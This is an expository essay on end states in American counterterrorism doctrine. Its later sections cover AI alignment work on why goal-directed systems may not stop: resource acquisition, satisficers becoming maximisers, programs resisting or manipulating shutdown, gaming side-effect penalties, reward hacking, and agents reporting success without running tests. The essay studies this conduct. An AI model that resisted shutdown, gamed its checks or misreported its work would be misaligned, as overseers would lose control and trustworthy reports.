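The American war against al-Qaeda continued after American forces left Afghanistan. By 2021 they had also fought its branches in Yemen and Somalia and its offshoot, the Islamic State, in Iraq, Syria and Libya. They killed many leaders, but the groups usually replaced them. Some officers and analysts thought governments had chosen aims that no army could achieve. Others thought the end state was the wrong planning tool for this kind of war, and some of their ideas entered American doctrine from 2017.

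### Eight end states

In June 2011, a few weeks after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the Obama administration published a national strategy for counterterrorism. Richard Ganske, an Air Force bomber pilot, counts eight end states in it in The Strategy Bridge's *Counter Terrorism, Continuing Advantage, and a Broader Theory of Victory*:

1. Protect the American people, homeland and interests
2. Disrupt, degrade, dismantle and defeat al-Qaeda, its affiliates and its adherents
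3. Prevent terrorists from developing, acquiring or using weapons of mass destruction
4. Eliminate safe havens
5. Build lasting counterterrorism partnerships and capabilities
6. Degrade the links between al-Qaeda and its affiliates
7. Counter al-Qaeda's ideology and reduce the causes of violence that it exploits
8. Deprive terrorists of the means they depend on

Ganske calls these admirable goals but says they are not end states, and he is right about most of them. Protection and prevention are never finished. Links and ideologies can always be weakened further, and the administration did not say how weak they had to become.

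"Defeat" and "eliminate" describe things that a force could finish, but the strategy softens both. It lists "defeat" after three lesser verbs, so an official could report success at disrupting al-Qaeda for decades. Under safe havens, it promises only to "contest and diminish" the space in which the group operates. It also counts "adherents" as part of the enemy, so anyone who took up the cause the next year would add to the work.

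The campaign against the Islamic State had a clearer marker of success, because the group governed cities and people could see when it lost them. In March 2019 Syrian fighters with American support captured the last village it held. But by then the official aim was the group's "enduring defeat", and American troops stayed in Syria. It was easy to confirm that the Islamic State had lost its territory, but there is no set point at which anyone can confirm that the loss will endure.

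### What makes a war endless

"Endless war" began as a complaint, and some analysts dismiss it as a slogan. Sterman (2021), in *Defining Endless Wars*, gives it a definition. He works at New America, a Washington think tank, and argues that a war becomes endless when two conditions hold for a long time with no change in sight:

1. One side has adopted objectives that it lacks the capability to achieve.
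2. That side is nevertheless in no danger of defeat.

Both conditions matter because a country that pursues impossible aims against a strong enemy eventually loses, and the war stops. Al-Qaeda could not seize American territory or keep American aircraft away from the battlefield, so the United States could keep fighting for as long as it chose without destroying the group. Sterman uses "end" to mean both a finish and an aim. The war continues indefinitely because the government has no aim it can achieve.

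The definition does not depend on troop numbers. A president can bring nearly all the troops home and continue the same war with raids and drones. Sterman cites Joe Biden's campaign promise to end the "forever wars". In the next sentence, Biden defined the remaining mission as defeating al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Under Sterman's definition, accompanying a foreign army into battle or giving it orders counts as war, but only training it does not.

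Aiming to defeat a terrorist group also causes trouble for a government that would privately settle for less. The aim makes negotiation look shameful. A scattered movement may have nobody with the authority to surrender for it, and a handful of men can carry on under its name. If a president stops anyway, critics will say, correctly, that the enemy is still out there.

One objection to calling a war endless is that it requires predicting the future. The Cold War looked permanent well into the 1980s and was over a few years later. Sterman accepts this, but replies that an unexpected ending doesn't make the earlier strategy coherent. That seems right, but his first condition is still hard to apply during a war. People in Afghanistan disagreed for years about what was achievable, and those in charge were often optimists.

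The definition also allows for permanent military tasks that aren't endless wars. American troops in South Korea achieve their objective every day that the North does not attack, though their task never finishes. Counterterrorism could be either, depending on how a government words the aim. The same drone missions might succeed every year at keeping al-Qaeda too weak to repeat the attacks of 2001, yet fail every year to defeat al-Qaeda and its adherents. With either aim, the campaign would be open-ended, with no terminal condition that the forces could bring about and confirm for themselves.

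### Who controls how a war ends

Anthony Cordesman, a strategist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, went further. In *The “End State” Fallacy* (2016), he argued that the United States could not control how any of its wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yemen would end, and that outside powers rarely can.

A serious war changes the society that fights it in ways none of the participants foresee. It displaces people, ruins some groups and enriches others, and leaves many people wanting revenge. By the time the fighting stops, the country the planners had in mind no longer exists. Other foreign powers also have plans, as when Turkey, Iran and Russia each wanted a different outcome in Syria from the one Washington wanted.

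Cordesman devotes much of the essay to figures showing how little a battlefield victory would settle. In September 2016, 4.8 million Syrians were refugees abroad, and 8.7 million of the roughly 17 million still in Syria were displaced. Ten million Iraqis needed help. Capturing Raqqa, the Islamic State's capital in Syria, would not give any of them a job or a working government. He also worries that talk of end states makes people forget how badly these countries were run before the wars, which is partly why the wars started.

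Cordesman's historical examples are less convincing. He points out that nearly every war in Europe led to another, that Americans spent a century dealing with the aftermath of their civil war, and that the settlement after 1945 did not prevent the Cold War. All of that is true, but an end state can be worth reaching even if new problems follow. The Allies, for example, demanded Germany's unconditional surrender and got it. Cordesman is more convincing about civil wars, where the outcome that outsiders want is a change in how a whole society behaves.

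He still wanted the United States to stay engaged in the Middle East, with patience, achievable goals and careful use of resources. His model of success was the Cold War, in which Americans kept up a civil and military effort for about half a century and adapted it as they went.

Sterman starts from similar facts but advises nearly the opposite, shrinking the aims until they are achievable and then stopping. He and Cordesman disagree mainly about which course is more dangerous. Cordesman thinks standing aside leads to the next war, while Sterman worries that staying could start a bigger one, since even the small American forces in Syria and Iraq had clashed with forces tied to Russia, Iran, Turkey and the Syrian government.

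### Where planning backwards fails

A narrower criticism concerns the planning method. Monk (2017), in *End State*, a paper for the US Air War College, accepts that working back from an end state is an excellent way to plan operations such as the Normandy landings or the expulsion of Iraq's army from Kuwait. In such cases the commander can describe the end state, and the staff can work out the steps to reach it.

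A standing plan for a region has no end point, because the countries in it will keep dealing with one another. If the manual requires staff to start from an end state anyway, they have to invent one. Monk thinks they tend to choose the defeat of an enemy force, because the method works best for that, and then neglect what comes afterwards. His examples are the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2011 air campaign that helped topple Muammar Gaddafi in Libya.

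The example of Iraq supports the argument less well than he suggests, because the staff failed to work back from the political goals in its own plan. That looks more like backward planning done badly than a reason not to do it.

Cordesman's essay also cites Kuwait, but as a victory that failed to produce a stable end state. Monk judges the outcome by one of President George H. W. Bush's stated aims, the departure of Iraq's army, while Cordesman judges it by another, the stability of the Gulf.

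For problems without a clear finish, Monk borrows from the Cynefin framework, Cynthia Kurtz and David Snowden's scheme for sorting problems by how well people can predict the results of their actions. A navigator plotting a flight has a complicated problem, with several good routes to a known destination. Someone intervening in another country's politics has a complex one, because the effects become visible only after the action. For complex problems, Monk advises trying something small, watching what happens and adjusting. Planners would look for a range of "good enough" outcomes instead of victory.

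Monk openly says that this approach requires commanders to accept many small failures. But a failed experiment in a war may mean losing a patrol or a village, which is far more serious than losing a prototype in a design studio. The range of acceptable outcomes also needs written limits, because without them nobody can tell whether the situation is inside the range. Once the staff has written those limits down, it has something very close to an end state in NATO's sense of an acceptable conclusion.

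### What politicians will commit to

In *The End of End State*, Davis (2016), a professor at the Army's staff college, attributes the problem to a clash between two professional cultures. Political leaders live with ambiguity and want to keep their options open. Military planners try to "plan away" ambiguity, and American doctrine at the time called for beginning with the end state in mind. They ask the president for certainty he doesn't have. Davis sees little use in trying to change either culture. He would instead change the military's vocabulary and approach, because he thinks most of the terms grew out of battlefield tactics.

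Kendrick (2018), in *Vice Versa*, describes how this goes wrong in practice. Civilian leaders want to compare the likely costs and results of several kinds of intervention and settle on an aim as they learn. But staffs following the usual procedure take the aim as given and look for the one best way to reach it.

President Obama ran into this in 2009, when the Pentagon offered him three sizes of troop surge for Afghanistan and he complained that they were all the same option. Monk uses the story to argue that presidents need wider choices, not end states. But in the same account Obama was also asking for an end state, which Davis thinks politicians can't supply. He says, "We don't have an end state", and objects that the plan is too open-ended, with neither victory nor defeat in ten years.

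The two positions can be reconciled. A president may be unable to commit to an end state at the start and still want his staff to tell him where each option leads. The staff could offer him two or three end states with an estimated cost for each, including one he would be slightly embarrassed to announce.

### Continuing advantage

The most radical alternative comes from Everett Dolman, whose book *Pure Strategy* (2005) Ganske follows. Dolman argues that a tactician's task ends with the battle, while a strategist acts for a state that will still exist afterward and still have enemies. The strategist therefore has no final victory to plan for and should seek continuing advantage, meaning a better position for whatever comes next.

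Ganske applies this to the drone campaign against al-Qaeda. Critics compared the strikes to mowing the grass, because new leaders kept replacing those killed. The comparison doesn't trouble him, because he thinks the strikes were never meant to achieve a final result. In his view, the administration's 2013 rules, which limited strikes to targets that posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, helped protect the longer-term political goal. He thinks no single terrorist is worth killing if the strike damages that goal. He also fears that a fixed end state would stop a government from adapting, since al-Qaeda changes in response to whatever has just worked against it.

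Much ordinary statecraft, such as a navy's protection of trade, has no end state. Ganske also keeps end states for tacticians, so soldiers on a raid would still know when to leave.

Ganske's argument is weak on how to measure progress. In his essay for The Strategy Bridge, he plays down territory, body counts and the number of leaders killed, which is understandable after Vietnam. He offers instead "a better state of peace", which an official could claim in almost any year. A government that was slowly losing could keep claiming an advantage until quite late. The comparison with mowing grass also assumes that strikes don't make the group grow faster. If a strike kills one commander but persuades his cousins to join, repeating it indefinitely is a bad idea, and officials could only discover that through some measure of the group's overall strength.

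### From campaigns to campaigning

Kendrick makes the most modest of these criticisms, and probably the most persuasive. He thinks an end state suits an operation but not a campaign. An operation is a limited piece of military work, and its commander can say when it is complete. A campaign serves a policy, and political leaders decide when it has become less necessary, usually in stages over many years. He complained that the manuals gave campaigns and major operations almost the same purpose, and that they used the term "military end state" throughout without defining it.

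His distinction fits the invented port operation, where the force could finish clearing the mines but could not settle the customs dispute. It is less helpful to the person who has to decide about the campaign. Kendrick's test is whether the effort has reached "a point of diminishing necessity relative to political calculus", and two honest advisers could disagree about that given the same facts.

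American doctrine was already moving in his direction. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* added a chapter on campaign planning for daily operations outside combat. It also reclassified contingency plans, which cover possible wars and crises, as branches and sequels of the campaign plans, so that war was treated as a departure from a main plan of permanent activity in a region.

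In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff published the *Joint Concept for Integrated Campaigning* to guide how the forces develop. It says that the terms "exit strategy", "military end state" and "termination criteria" imply "an unrealistically fixed political environment" when people use them at the strategic level. It keeps "military end state" for the success criteria of a specific operation. For a campaign, it introduces the term "sustainable outcome", which means achieving the aims of the policy, and says this is not the same as an end state.

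They also replaced the division of the world into peace and war with cooperation, competition below armed conflict, and armed conflict, and noted that the United States can do more than one of these with the same country at the same time. It might compete with China over access to the South China Sea while cooperating with it against pirates in the Indian Ocean, and no treaty will mark the end of a relationship like that.

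A year later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Competition Continuum* (2019) brought these ideas closer to doctrine, though it is a note and the formal manuals take precedence where they conflict with it. It recommends that commanders think in terms of "campaigning rather than of campaigns". In a long competition, according to the note, a force "does not win or lose but is in the process of winning or losing". Its main example is the Cold War. Planners would have learned nothing by labelling the Berlin airlift a preparatory phase and Vietnam a decisive one, as if four decades of rivalry were a single operation.

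Under the 2020 edition of *Joint Planning*, standing campaign plans follow objectives instead of an end state, but lower-level operational planning still aims to attain the military end state, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*. That is roughly the division Kendrick wanted. The old habit persists, though. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to seek "sustainable and acceptable end states" with their partners two pages after arguing that definite end states don't fit enduring competition.

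### Assessment and upkeep

Without an end state, a commander needs some other way to know what the government wants. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supplied a scale of how much the government aims to achieve. In armed conflict, it can choose to defeat an enemy, deny the enemy its aims, or degrade the enemy as far as resources allow. In the Second World War, for example, the Allies set out to defeat Germany first and, for the time being, only to deny Japan further gains. For competition short of war, the choices listed in 2018 are to improve the American position, to hold it, or to do what limited means allow and accept that the rival may gain. A commander can use the scale to judge how much effort and risk the government will accept, but not when to stop.

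Periodic assessment is supposed to do part of that job. When the staff designs a campaign, it records why it expects the campaign to work. It then picks indicators that would show whether the reasoning holds, and keeps comparing results with expectations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list seven events that may call for a rethink:

- new policy direction or guidance
- an assessment that challenges the staff's understanding of the situation or the approach
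- a scheduled review that reveals a problem
- failure to make the required progress
- key assumptions or reasoning that prove wrong
- unexpected success
- a major event that transforms the situation

Using the list would have improved planning in Afghanistan, because staffs would have had to write down the assumption that better services would make Afghans trust their government, and look for evidence against it.

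But the proposed response to each event is to "reframe", which can mean anything from a small adjustment to new objectives and a reorganisation. The Joint Chiefs do not mention ending the campaign as a possible result. "Required progress" also depends on somebody having said how much is required, and by when.

The other replacement for an end state is upkeep. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "perpetuation" to mean deliberate action to sustain an outcome after the policy's aim has been achieved, and they expect the work that follows a war to last years or even decades. If a result needs foreign soldiers indefinitely, the job is unfinished by NATO's "self-regulating" standard, but under the American concept it can be a success that somebody has to maintain.

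South Korea shows that the American version can work. But a government may keep paying for permanent upkeep after it has stopped being worthwhile. The Joint Chiefs list six risks of adopting their concept, including accidental escalation and plans too complex to carry out, but they don't list the risk of carrying on for too long.

### The case for keeping a terminal condition

Defenders of the end state can argue that unless someone has defined success, nobody can say that a war has failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that every setback contains the possibility of future success. That is fair as history, but a general who reports each lost district as a setback in a continuing process can never be shown to be wrong. In 2007, auditors could tell Congress that Iraq had missed most of its benchmarks only because Congress had written them down.

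Critics can answer that regular assessment provides the same check, and it could if people outside the command chose the indicators, set the thresholds in advance and published the results. The record in Afghanistan is discouraging because the command stopped rating control of districts while the war was going badly.

The uncertainty also harms partners. PolicyEd, an educational site run by the Hoover Institution, warns that confusion about the end state destroys trust that took years to build, and says a strong military cannot make up for an unclear political aim. It also describes strategy as a process rather than an endpoint, so the two camps disagree less than some of their titles suggest.

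The second reply is that a campaign without an end state can cost more than it appears to. With an end state, someone eventually has to ask whether the force has reached it. Without one, the campaign continues until someone objects, and each year the cost of staying another year looks small compared with the danger of leaving. Sterman accuses people who call counterterrorism cheap of totaling its costs before the war is over. A small deployment may cost little for ten years and then lead to a clash with Russia or Iran.

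The same reasoning works against withdrawal, because the harm from leaving also appears late. In 2012 the departure from Iraq seemed to have done little harm, but two years later the Islamic State held Mosul. A government cannot know the full consequences of staying or leaving when it decides, but it can choose which side has to make its case. The law that Congress passed in September 2001, which successive presidents have used to fight al-Qaeda and then the Islamic State, had no expiry date, so anyone who wanted to stop had to make the case for stopping. If the authority had expired every two years, a president would have had to explain what another two years would achieve.

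The third reply is that the critics blame end states for the choices of the people who set them. Sterman holds that only achievable objectives can end an endless war. Seeking continuing advantage in Afghanistan would not have brought a democratic, self-supporting state any closer. This reply is very strong for Iraq and Afghanistan. Most of the failures that critics attribute to end states came from aims that were too large or too vague, and the critics' own vocabulary does little to prevent such aims.

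The case for requiring an end state is much weaker for permanent tasks. Nobody can honestly write an end state for deterring North Korea, or for stopping a network of small cells from regrouping. A staff that has to produce one will invent it or use a withdrawal date instead. It would do better to admit that the task is ongoing. The government can then state the condition it wants to maintain, how much it will spend each year, and who must agree to renew the task. A legislature can check all of these without an end state.

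### Yemen in 2025

A short American air campaign against the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, tested both sides of the argument. The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. They paused around the time of the Gaza ceasefire in January 2025, then threatened to resume their attacks against Israeli vessels. The United States began bombing them shortly after that threat, on 15 March.

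American leaders described the aim in different ways. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the bombing would end when the Houthis stopped shooting at American ships and drones. A few days later, President Trump wrote that the Houthis would be completely annihilated. Hegseth gave a terminal condition that any ship's captain could help confirm. Trump's aim came close to meeting Sterman's conditions for an endless war, because air strikes were unlikely to annihilate the Houthis and the Houthis could not defeat the United States.

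By late April, CENTCOM had reported more than 800 targets hit and a 69 per cent fall in Houthi ballistic missile launches. The number of targets measured American effort. The fall in launches came closer to measuring the effect of the strikes, but the Houthis may have been either running out of missiles or saving them.

On 6 May Trump announced that the bombing would stop under an understanding that Oman had brokered. The Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone but said they would continue to attack Israel. Trump said the Houthis had capitulated, while they said the Americans had backed down.

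This gives some support to the defenders of end states. A narrow condition let a president stop after less than eight weeks instead of pursuing annihilation for years. He could have stopped without it, but he would have found the decision harder to explain.

In July the Houthis sank two merchant ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*, within a few days of each other. Neither ship was American, so the understanding did not cover them, but officials had also justified the bombing as a defence of free navigation for everyone. Cordesman's argument fits here because the Houthis linked their attacks to the war in Gaza, which American pilots over Yemen could not end.

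Dolman would ask whether the United States was better placed in July than in March. Its own ships were probably safer, but the Houthis were still armed and could still close the route to other ships. Many shipping companies kept sending their vessels round the southern tip of Africa.

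## Why a simple goal may give an AI system no reason to stop

In Yemen, a narrow aim made it easier for a president to stop bombing. But researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have argued for years that a small, definite goal won't necessarily make a machine stop. Even when the goal has a clear end, the machine can gain by carrying on, because it is never quite certain that it has met the goal.

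### The cauldron and the paperclips

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates the problem with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom keeps fetching pails until the workshop floods. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment, treats the broom as a computer program. The program scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and it looks for the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

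If the program estimates a 99.9 per cent chance that the cauldron is full and has pails to spare, adding one more can still raise that chance slightly, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean a little above the brim. This is true even though the goal looks modest, with no reward for filling a second cauldron or for getting water on the floor.

Soares finds two faults in Mickey's program. The score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor, and the program makes the expected score as high as it can. Fixing either fault would usually prevent the flood. The program would stop before flooding the floor if the score gave enough weight to keeping it dry, and it would rarely run long enough for that omission to matter if it stopped once the cauldron looked full.

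*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once the machine has made them, it can use spare resources to test whether they meet the specification, correct any that don't, and then test them again. Each round helps less than the one before, but if no other action has a higher expected utility, the machine keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

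More evidence can't make it completely certain that the cauldron is full. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article on a website that explains alignment problems, bases this on Cromwell's rule, the principle that a reasoner should never give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The broom's camera may be faulty or its memory corrupted, so however full the cauldron looks, some more laborious plan would make success a little more likely.

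### What another check is worth

Suppose that success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the machine estimates a 0.990 chance that it has finished the task. It can check its work once more and repair any fault it finds. If the check catches nine faults in ten, the chance of failure falls from 0.010 to 0.001, and the chance of success rises to 0.999. The check is worth 0.999 − 0.990 = 0.009, so the machine should run it whenever its downsides amount to less than 0.009.

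More generally, let *p* be the chance of success if the machine stops now, *p′* the chance if it acts once more, *V* the value of success and *c* the cost of the action. The machine acts again whenever

*V* × (*p′* − *p*) > *c*

Checking is useful to a machine told to fill a cauldron because the machine can fix the problem if the cauldron isn't full. If it couldn't, a check might raise or lower its estimate of success, but wouldn't change that estimate on average.

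A second check of the same quality would be worth 0.0009 and a third 0.00009. If each check subtracts 0.001 from the machine's score, the machine makes the first check and stops. If checks subtract nothing, it makes all of them, although those after the first add less than 0.001 in total. The machine weighs only the losses that its own score includes, and the broom's score doesn't fall when Mickey's workshop floods.

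People seldom get caught in this loop, because checking takes time and resources they need for other things. Someone who has checked the oven twice still has a train to catch, and a military force has to feed and pay its soldiers while it waits for proof that a peace will hold. People also get bored. Soares points out that a designer could program a machine to tire, but that searching for better actions does not by itself make a program tire.

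### Capping the reward

One proposed remedy is to put a ceiling on the reward, so that the machine gains nothing from extra cauldrons or paperclips. But the broom's score already has a ceiling of 1. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a similar machine, which scores 1 if it paints at least one car pink. It gets no credit for a second pink car, but it still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If painting every car within reach makes it slightly more certain that at least one is pink, the machine paints them all.

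A gentler version makes each extra unit of reward worth less than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to value money and computing power this way, so that a system would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. This is meant to make gambling on seizing power less attractive than cooperating, and it may help. It does little for the broom, because a goal that is either met or missed has only two values, with no extra units of reward that could be made worth less.

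### Accepting "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon called it *satisficing* when people stop searching once they find something acceptable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person looking for an apartment, who stops at the first one that is good enough. The person's target is a range of acceptable outcomes, and reaching it ends the search.

A designer can give the broom a similar rule by letting it carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. A machine at 0.990 has then already done enough. Unlike a cap, this rule applies to the expected score, which includes the machine's uncertainty. Arbital tentatively accepts that this gives the goal a stopping point.

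*A Little Puzzle about Termination* offers a way to keep the machine from checking forever whether it is really 95 per cent sure. The machine only has to be that sure, so a program that halts when its estimate passes 0.95 doesn't need a second estimate of how good the first one is. A commenter warned against writing the estimate into the goal itself, though, because the machine could then score well by tampering with its own beliefs.

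The harder problem is that the rule allows too many plans. Flooding the workshop also gives a better than 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron, and the rule gives the broom no reason to prefer the plan with fewer pails.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that one especially dangerous plan a satisficer could accept is to rewrite its own code and become a maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Since a satisficer sometimes takes a lower-scoring action, a maximiser with the same goal will do at least as well in expectation, unless others punish it for being one. If the original task is complicated and the rewrite is easy, the rewrite may be the simplest way to reach the satisficer's threshold.

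Readers correctly objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. It would be indifferent, so the word "want" in the title is too strong for such cases. But one commenter found a case in which the machine does have a reason. A satisficer that needs an expected 9 paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer it would accept the 9, because they meet its target, so before the toss it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too few. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so the machine can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser.

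Another commenter replied that a machine able to choose its whole strategy before the toss would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. But a satisficer that does this acts as a maximiser would in this game.

A machine that can't alter its own code may still be able to build another machine that maximises. It may also be able to add a step to its plan that picks the highest-scoring option, since that is as easy as picking any other. Armstrong's objection therefore shows that a "good enough" goal permits extreme behaviour, and sometimes requires it. It doesn't show that a satisficer will usually behave that way, because that depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable plans.

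*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a variant in which the target has an upper limit as well as a lower one. The method also allows separate limits for different events. Mickey could ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron and at most a 1 per cent chance of a flood. This improves on a single threshold, but he has to think of the flood in advance.

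### Deadlines and switches

A designer can also count only the results up to a set time. In Arbital's example, the broom has until 1pm. After that, nothing the broom does can change whether the cauldron was full at 1pm, so *p′* equals *p* and adding another pail gains nothing, even if there is no penalty for adding it.

The goal has to include a deadline. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow suggested that a machine told to bring a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. This is convincing only until the milk arrives. After that, if there is some chance that the carton holds something else, the machine can still gain by testing it and going back to the shop. If the goal is to bring the milk within the next ten minutes, the machine has no reason to continue after that time, because nothing it does then can affect whether it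 met the goal.

But the deadline doesn't restrain the broom before 1pm, so it could pour all morning and flood the workshop by noon. The deadline also gives the broom no reason to care what happens afterwards. If it has built helpers that keep pouring, it gains nothing by switching them off. Many tasks also need lasting results, and a 1pm deadline is little use if the broom has to keep the cauldron full all winter.

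Mickey could instead switch the broom off. If this makes the cauldron less likely to be full, it lowers the program's expected score, so a program capable enough to predict this has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Soares considers changing the score so that pressing an off button changes the program's goal to being suspended. The program then has a reason to encourage or prevent the button press, depending on which goal is easier to reach.

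Designers can try to remove that reason by balancing the two scores, so that the program's expected utility is the same whether or not someone presses the button. Soares explains that the program then acts as if a press were impossible. It wouldn't deliberately tamper with the button, but it would accept a software update that deleted the button's code as useless. In 2017 he knew of no method that solved all these problems together. These problems arise only for a system that can understand and interfere with its own switch. For a weaker program, a step limit enforced by separate software works well, although it may stop the work halfway.

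### Charging for effort and side effects

Given the inequality, a more direct remedy would be to make *c* larger than zero. If each pail lowers the broom's score by 0.001, the broom stops when the next pail would raise the chance of success by less than 0.001.

Someone has to choose the size of the penalty for using resources. If it is too low, the broom wastes a lot of water to become only slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. If it is too high, the broom stops early, and if the total penalty for filling the cauldron is more than 1, the broom never starts. The penalty must also cover work that the broom passes on to others. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* who favoured a penalty on resource use noted that it should apply to any agents the machine creates to act for it. Otherwise the broom could build a second broom to do the pouring and incur a penalty only for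 building it.

A penalty on pails still doesn't account for the state of the floor. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Soares quotes, has explained that such omissions are dangerous because a system whose objective depends on only some of the things it can change will often push the others to extreme values. Nobody can list everything that a capable machine might disturb, so some researchers would penalise side effects in general, measured by how much the system changes the world.

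A general penalty for side effects can go wrong too. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* says a machine might freeze everything within reach so that less of it changes, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices their cars are pink. Because the machine searches for the lowest possible penalty, any flaw in the definition of "change" gives it a way to score better. Arbital therefore recommends combining a small goal and a penalty for side effects with a limit on how hard the machine searches. A machine that accepted a fairly small impact, instead of the smallest possible one, would be less likely to find such a flaw.

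### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which provides such a limit. The designer starts with a set of actions that are reasonably safe on average, such as the things people do when asked to fill a cauldron, weighted by how often they do them. The machine ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random.

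Suppose the set contains 10,000 equally likely ways of filling a cauldron. One of them floods the workshop and does damage of 1,000, and the rest do none, so the average damage is 0.1. Flooding the workshop makes it very certain that the cauldron is full, so a maximiser could well choose that action and cause damage of 1,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses at random among the best 100 actions. Even if the flood is one of them, the quantilizer has only a one in a hundred chance of picking it, so the expected damage is 10.

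That expected cost is 100 times the trusted set's average, the maximum possible. Keeping only the best hundredth can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as before. So if costs are never negative, the expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the set's average, where *q* is the fraction kept. The bound holds even for harms the designer forgot to put in the score, which is its main advantage over a list of penalties.

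A quantilizer also takes its stopping point from the people it imitates. Most people who fill a cauldron look at it and walk away. The best 1 per cent by expected utility may look three times, but they probably won't spend the rest of the year collecting water. It would be bizarre for a person to build a maximiser to do the job, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. This answers much of Armstrong's objection.

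The protection depends on how safe the trusted set is, because the quantilizer can make an action in that set up to 100 times as likely. If the set contains a disaster with a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer may raise that to one in 10,000. A machine that makes 10,000 independent choices at that risk has about a 63 per cent chance of causing the disaster at least once. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer may also be of little use for a task that people almost never manage, since even the best 1 per cent of their attempts may fail.

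Quantilizers also face a practical obstacle. An author of the risk-aversion proposal said, in reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, that how to train one is an open problem.

### Agents that stop too soon

One objection is that nobody has built an AI system that works like the broom. Present AI agents run on language models, which learn from examples and feedback to produce the next piece of text or the next command. They don't normally list every possible action and calculate an expected utility for each. They also often have the opposite fault from endless checking and stop before the work is finished, for example by reporting success without running the tests.

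The objection accurately describes most current agents, so the cauldron is poor evidence about how they behave. But developers can train agents through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an agent rewarded for grabbing trash, where training strengthens the patterns that lead it to grab. Training could strengthen persistence in the same way, without the agent ever calculating anything.

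Suppose that an agent in training gets a reward of 1 for passing a test and no penalty for extra steps. If it passes 90 per cent of the time when it stops at once and 92 per cent when it checks its work first, training will tend to favour the check. If the developer deducts 0.03 for the check, training will tend to favour stopping, because the check raises the expected reward by only 0.02. The same inequality applies, but the training process makes the comparison and the developer sets the penalty.

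This reply supports a weaker conclusion than the original thought experiment does. Training may strengthen only a narrow habit, such as running the tests once more, which is far from acquiring resources without limit. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* counts even a tendency to close brackets in code as a motivation, and distinguishes having motivations from having a coherent long-term goal. The reward also depends on what the developer measures. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, so a system trained to persist may keep looking for unintended ways to pass the test.

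Soares warned that a system trained to score well can learn a goal that matches the developer's score in training but not in new situations. Even if a developer sets the right penalty for each step, the agent may stop at the right point on practice tasks but not on a longer job. A high penalty may also teach it to give up early.

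## How AI agents decide that they are finished

An AI agent is a language model inside an ordinary computer program. The model does nothing between calls. The program calls it, acts on the reply, and then either calls it again or stops. A typical loop runs like this:

1. The program sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with text, with a request to use a tool (such as running a command or looking up a customer's account), or with both.
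3. If the reply includes a request, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The program applies its stopping rule. Unless the rule tells it to stop, it goes back to step 1.

When people say that an agent decided to stop, they usually mean that something in the model's reply matched the rule in step 4.

### Where the signal to stop comes from

Most developers build on a framework, ready-made software that includes the loop. For *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) looked up the stopping rule in 17 widely used frameworks, finishing in September 2026. In 13 of them, the loop normally ends on a signal that the model produces. Three leave the decision to the program. The developers of the remaining one, CrewAI, documented a step limit but no rule for a normal finish. The researchers picked the frameworks to cover a range of products, so 13 out of 17 does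 not measure market share.

| Signal | What ends the loop | Examples | Who judges that the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool call | The model replies with text and asks for no tool | Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI Agents SDK | The model, sometimes by accident |
| Completion call | The model calls a tool reserved for finishing | smolagents, the classic version of AutoGPT | The model |
| Hard bound | A counter reaches a limit on steps, time or money | Semantic Kernel (5 rounds by default), Vercel AI SDK (20 steps) | Nobody |

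A few frameworks instead look for an agreed phrase in the model's text, which works much like a completion call. Many frameworks back up the model's signal with a hard limit.

When the stopping rule is a missing tool call or a completion call, the model judges whether its own work is done. The MetaGPT framework's developers describe their loop as running "until the role thinks it is time to stop", where a role is an agent with an assigned job. A completion call at least requires the model to state that it has finished. If the rule is a missing tool call, the model can end the job by writing "Next I'll notify the participants" without including the tool call that would notify them.

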